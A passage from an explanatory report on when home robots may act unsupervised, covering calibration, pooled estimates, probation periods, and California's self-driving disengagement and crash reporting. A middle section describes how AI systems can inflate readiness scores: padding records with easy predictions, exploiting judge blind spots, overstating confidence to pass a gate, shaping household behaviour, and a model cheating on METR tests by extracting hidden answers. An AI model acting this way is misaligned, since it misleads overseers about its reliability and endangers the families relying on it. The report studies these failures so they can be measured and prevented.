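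The comparison with a thermostat has limits. A thermostat controls only temperature, and its usual mistake is a room a couple of degrees too warm, which anyone can fix by turning a dial. The learning thermostat is still useful evidence, because it had trouble with people's habits and intentions even though its job required no physical skill.

### Which differences researchers have tested

Homes differ in many ways, and the evidence covers them very unevenly.

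| Difference | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Layout, furniture and objects | Varied across the 30 homes in the Helix 2.5 test, but the accounts give no results by home |
| Lighting | Varied in the same test; Cowling's robot arm started more often in brighter light |
| Routines | Simulated households, and interviews with Nest owners |
| Conflicting rules among members | Basich and colleagues' data on two safety drivers in a self-driving prototype, not from a home |
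| Children and pets | Simulated disturbances only |
| Visitors | None in the cases here |
| Disability | A gate designed for people with tremor, tested on recordings of people who move smoothly |
| Change over time | A simulated person who changes a preference, and a real one who changes how they wipe a whiteboard |

The table runs from mostly objects at the top to mostly people at the bottom. Researchers can rent a house and scatter toys in it more easily than they can include a two-year-old in a test. Gulf News names children, pets, stairs, fragile items and hot appliances among the things a robot in daily use would have to cope with. A failure involving a child is also likely to do the most harm, so the threshold ought to be highest around children, where there is the least evidence.

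Conditions can also vary within a single home. Figure's *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy* notes that a living room changes constantly, with objects scattered unpredictably and furniture that leaves only narrow paths. A robot may do well on a weekday morning and badly after a birthday party. An average for the home would hide that difference, just as an average over many homes hides the ones where the robot does badly.

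### Calibration by group

One remedy is to require calibration within each group of similar homes instead of only overall. In symbols, for every group g and every confidence c,

P(Y = 1 | C = c, home in group g) = c

Suppose four of the ten homes in the example have a dog, including both of the bad ones. The success rate in homes with a dog is then 78%, the average of two homes at 98% and two at 58%, and in homes without one it is 98%. After calibration by group, the robot reports 0.78 or 0.98. With the threshold at 0.8, it acts alone only in the six homes without a dog and fails there 2% of the time.

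This protects the two bad homes but also stops the robot from acting unsupervised in two good ones. The average expected cost per chore falls only from 0.50 to 0.46, because the cost of deferring now applies in four homes. If the gate deferred only in the two bad homes, the cost would be 0.28. Owning a dog is only a rough sign of whatever makes a home difficult, such as hair on the floor or a bowl in the way.

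Finer groups would do better but need more data. Six yes-or-no features (pets, small children, carpets, dim light, clutter, a wheelchair user) define 64 groups. At 100 attempts with known outcomes per group, the number Zollo and Zemel used to fit their curves, the maker would need 6,400 attempts, and some groups would contain hardly any homes. The list might also omit the feature that matters.

Grouping can also be unfair. A maker with little data from the homes of disabled people might block its robot there by default, even though they may benefit most from it. Collecting more data from these homes would be better than blocking the robot permanently. In the meantime, the robot could start there under supervision, as it should everywhere else.

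### Combining the fleet's record with the home's own

A home's own results are the most relevant evidence about that home, but at first there are very few of them. The usual compromise is a pooled estimate, a weighted average of the home's success rate and the average over all homes:

estimate = [n / (n + k)] × home's rate + [k / (n + k)] × average rate

Here n is the number of attempts in this home. The number k says how many attempts the average over all homes is worth, and it depends on how much homes differ. If μ is the average success rate and τ² is the variance between homes,

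k = μ(1 − μ)/τ² − 1

In the example, μ is 0.90 and τ² is 0.0256, so k is about 2.5. Homes differ so much that the fleet's data counts only as much as two or three attempts in your kitchen. The estimate starts at 0.90. If the first attempt fails, the estimate drops to 0.64 and the robot loses its permission. After six successes in ten attempts it is 0.66, and after ten in ten it is 0.98.

The choice of k has a large effect. If the maker assumes that success rates vary between homes with a standard deviation of only 0.03, k is 99. A home where the robot has just failed four times out of ten then gets an estimated success rate of 0.87, and the robot continues to act without supervision. A maker that overestimates how similar homes are will give too little weight to the results from homes where the robot does badly.

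The only sound way to set k is to test the robot in many homes and publish the results for each. Some of the spread in those results is due to chance, which has to be removed before calculating k. With 14 trials per home and an average success rate of 56%, chance alone gives a standard deviation of 0.13. If the observed standard deviation were 0.19, the real differences between homes would have a standard deviation of about 0.14, and k would be about 11. Figure has the counts needed to do this calculation for Helix 2.5.

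### A cautious start in every home

The simplest protection is to supervise the robot's first attempts in each new home, however good its record is elsewhere. In the example, the family could watch ten chores and withhold permission to work unsupervised after two or more failures. This rule would catch 96% of the bad homes and wrongly hold back only 1.6% of the good ones. Ten chores would be enough because the two kinds of home differ so much.

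A cautious start is good at finding homes where the robot does very badly, but it often misses those where the robot is only slightly worse than advertised. If the robot succeeded 90% of the time in the worse homes instead of 58%, the same rule would catch only about a quarter of them. A family that can't tolerate a 10% failure rate needs a much longer trial, and a strict limit on failures would require at least the 59 successful wipes in a row from the earlier example.

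It also works only for conditions that occur during the trial. Ten quiet mornings won't show how the robot handles visitors. The permission could cover only the conditions people have watched, so that the robot goes back to asking when it detects an unfamiliar person in the room. That depends on the robot recognizing the new condition, and the activity-recognition models that Gaus and colleagues tested were often no less confident when the input was new.

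### When permission should expire

A home can change so much that the robot is effectively working in a different one. Demoting the robot after an error comes too late to prevent that error. A permission that expires on a set date, or lapses after certain events, can end before the robot makes a mistake such as spilling wine.

After a move, the layout, lighting and floors are new, so most of the old home's record no longer applies. Some of it may still apply if, for example, the robot did well partly because the family keeps its surfaces clear, since that habit will move with them. A reasonable rule is to go back to the pooled estimate, perhaps with a small bonus for the old record, and supervise the first chores again.

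After a baby arrives, the robot may pick up small objects as well as before, but leaving one on the floor does much more harm once the baby can crawl. If missing an object used to be five times as bad as deferring and is now 100 times as bad, the confidence threshold for acting unsupervised rises from 0.8 to 0.99. A robot with a well-calibrated confidence of 0.95 should then lose its permission to do this chore alone, although its score hasn't changed. The threshold for folding towels can stay the same. Parents of a newborn have especially little time to supervise a robot, so they may prefer to stop using it for risky chores altogether.

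Many changes are too gradual for anyone to report, such as worn grippers or a slowly filling hallway. One way to allow for them is to give old attempts less weight. If each day's attempt counts λ times as much as the next day's, with λ slightly below 1, then however long the record gets, it is never worth more than

1 / (1 − λ)

attempts. With one attempt a day and a weight that halves every 60 days, that is about 87. Even after years without an error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would stay at roughly 3.4%. To get the bound down to 1%, the weight would have to halve only about every seven months, and the robot would then still be relying heavily on what it did last winter. A family can have a record that is recent or one that supports a strict limit, but for a chore that comes up once a day it can't fully have both.

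## How a robot could inflate its own score

Too few observations, an unfamiliar home or a badly fitted curve can make a readiness score too high or too low by accident. UniVLA's confidence was much too low, for example, and OpenVLA's was probably too high on longer tasks. But if a high score brings the robot a reward in training, or more freedom to act, its errors will tend to be on the high side.

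A robot's score can be inflated without the robot intending it. Suppose a maker trains 20 versions of its software, all with a true success rate of 90%, tests each on 100 chores and ships the version with the best result. On average, that version will have scored about 95%. The extra five points are luck, and on average they would disappear in a second test on new chores. But if a version scores higher because it avoids hard cases or overstates its confidence, a second test will give the same inflated score, and training that rewards the score will reinforce that behavior.

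There appears to be no published case of a home robot inflating its readiness score. The evidence comes from language models, simulated learners, programs that judge videos of robot arms, and online experiments with people.

### Adding easy predictions

Suppose a robot makes 1,000 silent predictions. In 900 routine cases, such as whether the lights will go off at bedtime, it is right 99.5% of the time. In 100 unusual ones, such as what a guest will want, it is right half the time. Its agreement is

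(900 × 0.995 + 100 × 0.5) / 1,000 = 94.6%

If it makes 4,000 more routine predictions, its agreement becomes

(4,900 × 0.995 + 100 × 0.5) / 5,000 = 98.5%

The robot has learned nothing and has made 20 more mistakes. If the threshold is 95%, just 100 extra routine predictions are enough for it to pass. A robot rewarded for agreement could make them by predicting every half hour that the sofa will stay where it is.

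A proper scoring rule doesn't prevent this, because it rewards honest reporting of confidence in each prediction but doesn't control which predictions the robot makes. If the robot honestly reports 0.995 for routine cases and 0.5 for unusual ones, the extra predictions still cut its Brier score from 0.029 to 0.010.

The mix of successes and failures in a test has already inflated at least one published score. RoboFAC is a model that judges from a video whether a robot completed its task, and its developers reported an accuracy of 80.6%. But 79.7% of the attempts in their test were failures, so a program that always answered "failure" would have been almost as accurate. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested RoboFAC on 30 failures and 30 successes. RoboFAC labelled all the failures correctly, but it labelled 28 of the successes as failures.

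One remedy is to calculate accuracy separately for routine and unusual cases, then average the two figures. The robot that added routine predictions would get about 75% (the average of 99.5% and 50%) however many it added. But someone other than the robot has to sort the cases into routine and unusual before seeing the results.

Another remedy, which needs no sorting, is to compare the robot with a simple rule that always predicts the usual event. Suppose this rule is also right in 99.5% of routine cases but never in unusual ones. The 4,000 extra predictions then cut the robot's lead over the rule from five percentage points to one, so padding the record makes the robot look worse on this measure.

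### Judging its own work

No family will watch a recording of every chore, so the robot's maker may use a vision-language model to judge whether the robot succeeded. If the model counts some failures as successes, the measured success rate will be too high. If the maker also trains the robot on these judgments, the robot can learn to fail in ways the model doesn't detect.

Navasardyan and colleagues tested 13 such judges on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, had an average balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing gives 0.5. The judges did well when they could tell the outcome from which object had moved, but badly when it depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully in its hole. None scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks of that kind.

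Thirty of the recordings show scripted failures in a household kitchen. Gemini 3 Flash recognised 12 of them in the main comparison and 17 in another run, so it judged 60% of these failures to be successes in the first run and 43% in the second. If a home robot succeeded in 70 of 100 chores, and its judge accepted all 70 successes and 60% of the failures (18 of 30), the reported success rate would be 88%.

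To find out why the judges missed failures, Navasardyan and colleagues read some of the reasoning of another model, Gemma-4-31B-it. The reasoning often described the evidence as doubtful, but the model answered "success" anyway. In one recording, the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl, but the model wrote that the apple was clearly visible in the bowl. The researchers read only a small share of the errors and followed no fixed protocol, so this bias towards "success" is an impression rather than a measurement. RoboFAC and one other specialised judge had the opposite bias and called almost everything a failure.

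*Guardian* (2025) reports that a judge trained for this job recognised 91% of successful attempts and 76% of failed ones on the paper's own test sets. It caught 96% of the failures in which the robot made no progress, but only 61% of those in which the robot left the right object in the wrong place or state.

This difference could let training inflate the score. Suppose the robot puts 70 of 100 cups in the right place and makes no progress with the other 30. This judge would count about 65 successes. If training on the judge's verdicts then led the robot to leave those 30 cups in the wrong place, the judge would count about 75 successes, although the robot would still put only 70 cups where they belong.

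A robot's own report of success can be just as unreliable. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) examined 500 simulated attempts at each of two tasks, all of which the robot had reported as successes. But 47.6% of the attempts to move an object from one gripper to another had failed, as had 31.8% of the attempts at an insertion task. The researchers varied the objects' positions and friction between attempts, so the failure rates depend on how much variation they chose.

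A judge trained for one robot can do much better. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained a judge on 52,598 records of attempts, and it reached a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on 268 new attempts by one model of robot arm. But such results may not carry over to other robots and tasks. Navasardyan and colleagues compared five specialised judges with the general models their developers had started from. Averaged over all the sources, every specialised judge did worse than its original, some slightly and others clearly.

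Navasardyan and colleagues also tried cropping the video to the area that determines the outcome. This raised Gemini 3 Flash's balanced accuracy by 2.3 percentage points. It corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. Cropping made the model slightly worse on the kitchen failures.

The most dependable check is for a person to watch a random sample of the supposed successes. In the example with a reported success rate of 88%, about a fifth of them are failures, so someone who watched 20 would find about four failures. The maker could then correct the success rate. It should also keep the judge that sets the score separate from the one that trains the robot, because training against a judge teaches the robot to exploit that judge's blind spots.

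### AI agents that overestimate their success

A robot could also judge whether it succeeded by reviewing its own work in words. The closest evidence comes from software. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 100 programming tasks to agents built on three AI models. A second agent built on the same model then reviewed each solution and estimated the chance it was correct.

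| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The estimates were far too high and barely distinguished good solutions from bad ones. Asking for them before the work began gave slightly higher AUROCs for all three models, perhaps because a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer. With only 100 tasks, however, those differences could be due to chance.

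Using a different model as the reviewer didn't solve the problem, because every combination of solver and reviewer was overconfident. GPT's estimates were 23 percentage points higher for its own solutions than for those of another model, but Gemini's were 19 points higher for GPT's solutions than for its own. Agreement between models didn't make their predictions reliable either. Before the work began, all three models predicted the same outcome for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

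Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The instruction lowered GPT's estimates about equally for good and bad solutions, so the ranking didn't improve. Platt scaling reduced GPT's ECE to 0.01, but it couldn't improve the ranking either.

*ResearchGym* (2026) describes the same habit in an agent doing machine-learning research. The agent wrote that its system was in a strong state when the average result was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the standard method. It had launched new runs without first checking whether its system worked.

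These studies measure overconfidence without showing what caused it. It could be an unintended result of training, and newer models may be better. Robots that clean floors also get different kinds of feedback than programs that fix software do. But a maker that let one of these overconfident models decide when a robot could act without supervision would start with a score that was much too high.

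### Reporting whatever the gate requires

Suppose a robot has a good estimate of its chance of success, p, but gains something by being allowed to act. The gate opens at a threshold τ. Reporting τ instead of p raises the expected Brier penalty by

(τ − p)²

With p = 0.80 and τ = 0.95, the extra penalty is 0.15² = 0.0225. If permission to act is worth more than 0.0225 in the same units, training will favour a report of 0.95. In general, a bonus b makes it worthwhile to overstate whenever

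p > τ − √b

A bonus of 0.01 makes overstatement pay for any p above 0.85. A bonus of 0.25 makes it pay for any p above 0.45.

A maker could easily create a large bonus by mistake. Suppose training gives the robot one point for each completed chore and nothing when it defers. If the robot has p = 0.80, permission to act earns it 0.80 points on average, about 36 times the penalty for overstating. Even a robot with a 36% chance of success would score higher by reporting 0.95 than by reporting 0.36.

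This kind of overstatement makes scores pile up at 0.95, with hardly any just below it. If the real chances of success behind these scores are spread evenly between 0.85 and 0.95, 10% of the attempts fail, instead of the 5% that the scores imply. A tester can look for the pile-up and check the success rate of those attempts separately.

It is better to remove the incentive. The threshold of 0.95 came from an error that costs 20 and a deferral that costs 1. If training uses the same costs, letting the robot act instead of deferring is worth

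1 − 20(1 − p)

The bonus is −3 for a robot with p = 0.80, zero at p = 0.95 and 0.8 at p = 0.99. It is positive only for a robot that should pass the gate, so a robot no longer gains by overstating its confidence. This works only if the training program detects the errors, which requires a reliable judge.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a language model to report honest confidence. Ordinary training for reasoning gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. They subtracted the Brier penalty:

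reward = Y − (c − Y)²

If the model honestly states its confidence as p, the probability that its answer is right, its average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model always gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Rewarding calibration alone would be a mistake, because a robot that deliberately drops every cup and reports a confidence of zero gets a perfect Brier score. The logarithmic penalty can cause the same problem even when the robot also earns a point for success. If the chance of success, p, is 0.5, an honest attempt earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while certain failure at zero confidence earns 0. The attempt is worth making only if p is above about 0.65. The logarithmic penalty could therefore teach a robot to fail on purpose, even though its harshness seemed attractive for hot liquids.

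The main test used questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, with some of the relevant paragraphs missing. The table compares ordinary training with the new reward. The last column is the average for six other question sets that neither model had trained on.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
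| Right answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

Calibration improved greatly with almost no loss of accuracy. Telling the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty reduced its ECE only to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and also uses the confidence the model expresses while reasoning.

Damani and colleagues' model had an ECE of 0.21 on other kinds of questions, seven times its ECE on the kind it had trained on. A home robot's calibration could worsen even more, because a new home may be a bigger change than a new set of questions. The training also gave no bonus for high confidence itself. The results therefore show that a reward can teach calibration, but not that a model would stay calibrated if it also earned a bonus for passing a confidence gate.

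### Making the household more predictable

A robot can raise its agreement score by predicting people better or by making them easier to predict. If it expects a family to cook pasta on Tuesdays and puts pasta on the counter every Tuesday, the family may cook pasta more often. The robot's predictions would then be right partly because it acted on them.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested when training favours this. In one experiment, a program had to predict two random numbers in each round, and the best guess for both was zero. But if it guessed more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number would be exactly zero in the next round. The program could therefore make the next round easier by making a worse guess in the current one.

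Ordinary training, which corrected the program after each guess, almost never taught it to change the numbers. The researchers then added an outer loop that trained many copies and regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With enough copies, the programs often learned to change the numbers. The task and the penalty were the same as before, but the outer loop kept the copies with the lowest error, including those that had made their own problem easier.

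A manufacturer that updates its robots by keeping the software version with the best agreement would be running an outer loop of this kind. This process could select a version that nudges families into fixed routines, even if no engineer intended it.

Krueger and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulated news service, where showing readers an article made them more interested in its topic. Adding the outer loop made the recommendations accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests more. When programs with and without the outer loop were compared at the same accuracy, the extra change appeared only above 60% accuracy. The researchers built the influence on readers into the simulation, so their result shows how training can exploit that influence but doesn't measure how strong it is in real life.

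To counter this, they rotated the programs through different copies of the environment, so that none would benefit from changes it had made. This largely worked with the random numbers but not in the news service. A robot maker could try the same thing by moving software versions between homes, but families might not like a robot whose behaviour keeps changing.

Calibration doesn't reveal this kind of influence. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) is part of the research Perdomo and colleagues began on "performative" predictions, which change the outcomes they predict. It proves that a predictor can be calibrated on the outcomes it helps bring about and still have the highest possible average error. Suppose a family clears the table half the time when the robot predicts 0.5, and always when it predicts 1. Both predictions are perfectly calibrated, but their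 Brier scores are 0.25 and 0, and neither score shows which prediction was better for the family.

Lower prediction error can be worse for people. *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (2020) gives the example of an app that tries to lower the stress of high-risk users. A platform that predicted their risk could reduce its error by making sure they became stressed.

People adapt to predictions, at least in a simple game. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, told 201 people that an AI had predicted whether they would take one box or two. There was no real predictor. The "AI" always predicted one box for half the participants and two for the rest. Over five rounds, the predictions' accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%.

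The rise came from the group that the AI predicted would take both boxes. The rules left one box empty after that prediction, so taking both was the only way to earn anything. These participants may have learned which choice paid. The result is still relevant to a home because a robot that sets out the pasta also makes the predicted choice easier.

The closest study of a home, *Potential Impacts of Smart Homes on Human Behavior* (Suman, Etemad and Rivest, 2021), is also a simulation. It paired simulated residents with a smart home that learned to control temperature and humidity. The residents sometimes began switching activities frequently and took longer to change their temperature settings. The study didn't test whether these changes improved the home's score.

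Acting on predictions can also lower the score, as it did with Patel and Chernova's simulated resident, who kept undoing the robot's moves.

To measure this influence, the robot could spend some days only watching and making predictions without showing them to anyone. If agreement is 95% on days when it acts and 80% on days when it only watches, its influence probably accounts for much of the difference. At ten predictions a day, about ten days of each kind would be enough to detect this gap, if the predictions are independent. People may keep habits they formed around the robot's actions even on days when it only watches, so it should also record what they did before it first acted. Only predictions from watching days should count towards permission to act unsupervised.

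### How the treatment of cheating changed a result

Testers also have to decide what counts as success. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, faced this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time.

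The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The estimate depended almost entirely on how it counted those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
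|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest of the three figures is at least 23 times the lowest, although the model and its answers were the same. METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

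The same choice would arise with a robot that clears the table. Suppose that in 100 attempts it puts the dishes in the dishwasher 80 times, hides them in a cupboard 12 times and breaks something 8 times. Its success rate is 80% if the tester counts hiding the dishes as failure, 91% if the tester leaves those attempts out, and 92% if the tester checks only that the table is empty. With a threshold of 90%, the robot may act without supervision under two of the three rules, so the tester should choose the rule before seeing the results and publish how many attempts ended in each outcome.

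## Readiness figures reported by the maker: California's disengagement counts

A maker that tests its own robot has a commercial reason to prefer the counting rule that gives the highest result. California's self-driving car tests show how such a figure can be used once it is public. For years, the state required companies testing these cars on its roads to report each disengagement, meaning each time the system or a safety driver (an employee at the wheel who monitors the car) ended autonomous driving. Journalists, campaigners and some of the companies divided the miles driven by the number of disengagements and treated the result as a readiness score. The state dropped the requirement in April 2026.

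### What counted as a disengagement

Under California's old definition, a disengagement occurred when autonomous mode ended because the technology had failed or because safety required the driver to take over immediately, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing. But according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Final Statement of Reasons* for its new rules, companies had to report any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones.

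If a driver takes over early because a delivery van is blocking the lane, the takeover counts under the second reading but perhaps not under the first. Since the two state documents describe the requirement differently, it is not surprising that companies also interpreted it differently.

Companies also didn't have to report testing on private roads or test tracks, in other states or in simulation, as CollisionWeek explained. A company could therefore find and fix its car's worst faults elsewhere before bringing it to California's public roads. That is a sensible way to develop a car, but it makes the public figure harder to interpret.

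### How the count became a readiness score

The campaign group Consumer Watchdog made early use of makers' disengagement reports in *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel*, concluding from them that the cars weren't ready to drive without human drivers. One maker, the car-parts company Delphi, had reported 178 disengagements in 3,125 miles, or about one every 18 miles.

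Companies publicized their miles per disengagement when the figure was good. Waymo, which now runs a driverless taxi service, announced that its figure had risen from 5,600 to 11,000, according to Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019). The article said that only the figures from Waymo and Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, suggested real capability, but it also called the statistic "messy" because teams reported different things.

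Two years later, *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) ranked Waymo first with 29,944.69 miles per disengagement and Cruise second with 28,520.34. The data aren't precise enough to justify the decimals. If a company had 20 disengagements in a year, one more would lower its figure by about 5%, which is about the gap between Waymo and Cruise.

Very large differences were probably meaningful, since reporting habits alone are unlikely to explain a gap between 18 miles and 11,000. The figure was much less useful for ranking the leaders or deciding whether any of them could do without a safety driver.

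Changes over time were also ambiguous. Consumer Watchdog reported that miles per disengagement at Nuro, another developer, fell from 2,044 in 2024 to 646 in 2025, and treated the drop as a bad sign. The software may have got worse, but Nuro may also have moved to harder streets or told its drivers to be more careful. The totals don't show which of these happened.

### Easier routes and slower interventions

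Suppose a car has one disengagement per 1,000 miles in the city and one per 20,000 on freeways. If it drives half its miles in the city, it averages about 1,900 miles per disengagement. If it drives only a tenth of its miles there, the average rises to about 6,900 with the same software.

Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder and chief technology officer, argued that the reports encouraged companies to test and demonstrate their cars in easier surroundings, according to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*. He also pointed out that Cruise's drivers sometimes took over out of courtesy to other road users or as a precaution.

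Courtesy takeovers can make a car seem less ready than it is, but precautionary ones create a more serious problem, because a company can improve its score by telling drivers to intervene later. Suppose a car gets into 100 worrying situations in 100,000 miles. If its drivers take over every time, it scores 1,000 miles per disengagement. If the company tells them to wait until a crash seems likely and they take over only 20 times, it scores 5,000, even though the testing has become more dangerous. Nobody seems to have shown that a company gave such an instruction, but it couldn't have been detected from the published figure.

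The leading companies themselves criticized the metric. Claims Journal (2020) quoted Cruise's Vogt calling it "a myth" that disengagements give a meaningful signal of readiness for commercial use. Waymo posted that the metric did not offer "relevant insights into the capabilities of the Waymo Driver". Both companies had an interest in less public scrutiny, but their criticism is fairly credible because both did well on the measure. Cruise's figure had risen 134% in 2019. GM Authority (2020) reported that Vogt did see some use for the data, because it gave the public a sense of what was happening in the tests.

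Cruise's later history supports his doubts. In October 2023 a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then moved again and dragged the person 20 feet. According to the State Assembly, Cruise lost its driverless permit after claims that it had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging. A count of takeovers by safety drivers is little help in predicting how a car will behave after a rare crash with nobody at the wheel, or how honestly its maker will report it.

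The old rules also required companies to file disengagement reports for testing but not for commercial service, when the count would have mattered most. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. It reported 3.3 million test miles for 2025. A home robot's supervision record would also end once the robot had permission to work alone.

### What California changed in 2026

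The California DMV formally proposed new rules in April 2025, revised them twice and adopted them on 28 April 2026. It was still publishing annual disengagement reports in February 2026, covering more than 9 million test miles (California DMV, 2026). It had decided to drop these reports during the revisions. In its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* of December 2025, it accepted requests to replace disengagements with failures that matter for safety. The industry had opposed any expansion of the old reports, so the companies being measured helped to choose the new measures.

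| New measure | What the company reports | How much it must interpret |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A safety driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation prevents the system from driving reliably | A lot: it has to decide why the driver took over |
| Immobilization | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it | Some |
| Hard braking during testing | The car slows by at least 3 m/s, braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, where the limit is 35 mph or more | Very little |
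| Crash | Any crash in California that meets the federal reporting rules | Some |

Companies also report their miles each month. The crash rule now covers commercial service as well as testing.

The new measures are better because they describe events more clearly connected to danger. But the first still depends on the company's judgement of what counts as a system failure. If a car misjudges a cyclist while every sensor and program works as designed, the company might decide that no system failed and leave the takeover out. The equivalent for a home robot would be a gripper that works as designed but picks up the wrong pan.

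Under the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must also test an ordinary car for 50,000 miles with a safety driver, then another 50,000 without one, before it can apply to offer a commercial service. These distances ensure some experience but prove little about severe failures. Even 50,000 miles without a serious crash would rule out only rates above about one crash per 16,700 miles.

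California's new rules let the DMV limit the size of a fleet or the places, hours, roads and weather in which it operates, whereas the old rules only let it suspend or revoke a permit. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the DMV banned Waymo's cars from state freeways in November 2026, calling them an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents. A home robot could similarly lose permission to carry glasses but still be allowed to fold towels.

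### A written argument instead of one number

Waymo says it decides whether to remove the safety driver by weighing several kinds of evidence, including simulation, closed-course tests, driving on public roads and hardware checks. It explains why the remaining risk is acceptable in a document that engineers call a safety case. Waymo doesn't base the decision on a single number, so a good result in one area can't simply cancel a bad one in another, as it could in Weston's five-factor index.

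California now requires companies that want to test without a driver to describe a safety case covering five areas: malfunctions, hazards that arise when the system works as designed, risks specific to AI, cybersecurity, and day-to-day operations. The second area would include the misjudged cyclist, which a count of malfunctions might miss.

A written argument can still be wrong or one-sided. The DMV asks the company to describe its evidence but not to hand over all of it, because the evidence can be technical and long. The DMV may consult outside experts, who must keep business secrets. It also dropped a proposal that companies send in a revised safety case within ten business days of any material change. The DMV could therefore rely on an argument about older software unless the company applies for a new permission or the DMV asks for an update.

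### What the crash data can show

Companies can less easily use a narrow definition to leave crashes out of their counts than disengagements, because crashes often leave damage, injured people and police reports. Companies reported 927 crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, in the 12 months before the June 2026 hearing. Since 2021 they had reported 218 crashes with injuries, including 183 with minor injuries and seven with serious ones, as well as two deaths.

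These totals cover all companies, not just Waymo. The State Assembly doesn't give the national mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. The totals also don't show who caused each crash. More than half of the crashes reported in California from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions, which might mean that people followed too closely or that the cars braked unexpectedly. That ambiguity is a good reason to collect braking data too.

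The companies file the disengagement reports themselves. NHTSA can investigate, and did so after complaints that Cruise's cars braked too hard. Waymo's researchers have published comparisons with human drivers in a peer-reviewed journal, where referees could examine the method, but the mileage came from the company. This is much more scrutiny than the thirty-home test of Helix 2.5 received, but less than an independent audit of the raw driving logs would provide.

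Self-driving cars can cause serious problems without crashing. When the power failed in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 and the traffic lights went out, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Before the new rules, the DMV learned of such stops only from the news and social media.

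Stopping and waiting for help is safe for one confused car on a quiet street, but a whole fleet doing it at once can block a city's streets. A maker of home robots that relies on remote operators would face the same problem if a faulty update made thousands of robots ask for help on the same evening. Each robot's average deferral rate wouldn't reveal this risk.

Shutting off the driving system can cause an accident. In October 2021 a test car from Pony.ai hit a road divider and a sign within 2.5 seconds of its driving system shutting down. The system shut down because of a harmless rounding error that the software could mistake for an error in the car's position. The shutdown would count as one disengagement in the log, the same as when a driver takes over out of courtesy.

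### Where the comparison with homes holds

A maker of home robots could publish an equivalent figure, such as chores completed per intervention by a remote expert. It could raise this figure by placing its first robots in tidy homes or by telling its experts to wait longer before stepping in. 1X planned to give its own employees priority for the first NEO robots. This is a reasonable precaution, but employees may be more patient than customers and better at setting up a task.

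Makers of home robots also face commercial pressure similar to that on self-driving car companies. Human supervision is expensive, and a robot that needs less of it is easier to sell, so the maker has a reason to choose a generous counting rule even if the robot hasn't learned to inflate its own score. The worst failures are also rare for both home robots and self-driving cars.

Homes would be harder to monitor than roads. Dozens of strangers see a car stop across a junction, but when a robot scalds someone in a kitchen, the only evidence may be the family's account and footage from the maker's own cameras. Publishing that footage could invade the family's privacy, so an outside checker would need controlled access to it.

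Under California's 2018 rules, a test driver needed training, three years of driving experience and a nearly clean licence. Someone who buys a home robot needs no comparable qualifications, so their failure to intervene is even weaker evidence of safety than a test driver's.

Chores are also a worse unit of measurement than miles. A mile on an empty freeway differs a lot from a mile in San Francisco, but both are miles of driving. "One chore" could mean turning off a lamp or lifting a pan of oil. Any public figure for home robots would need separate counts for each kind of task and a record of the harm from each failure.

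### Who could check a home robot's gate

An outside tester would need more than the maker's summary. The tester should choose the homes and the counting rule, record every attempt and deferral, and test the software version that customers will get. It should also see the cases in which a person intervened, since otherwise it can't tell whether the robot succeeded alone or with a supervisor's help.

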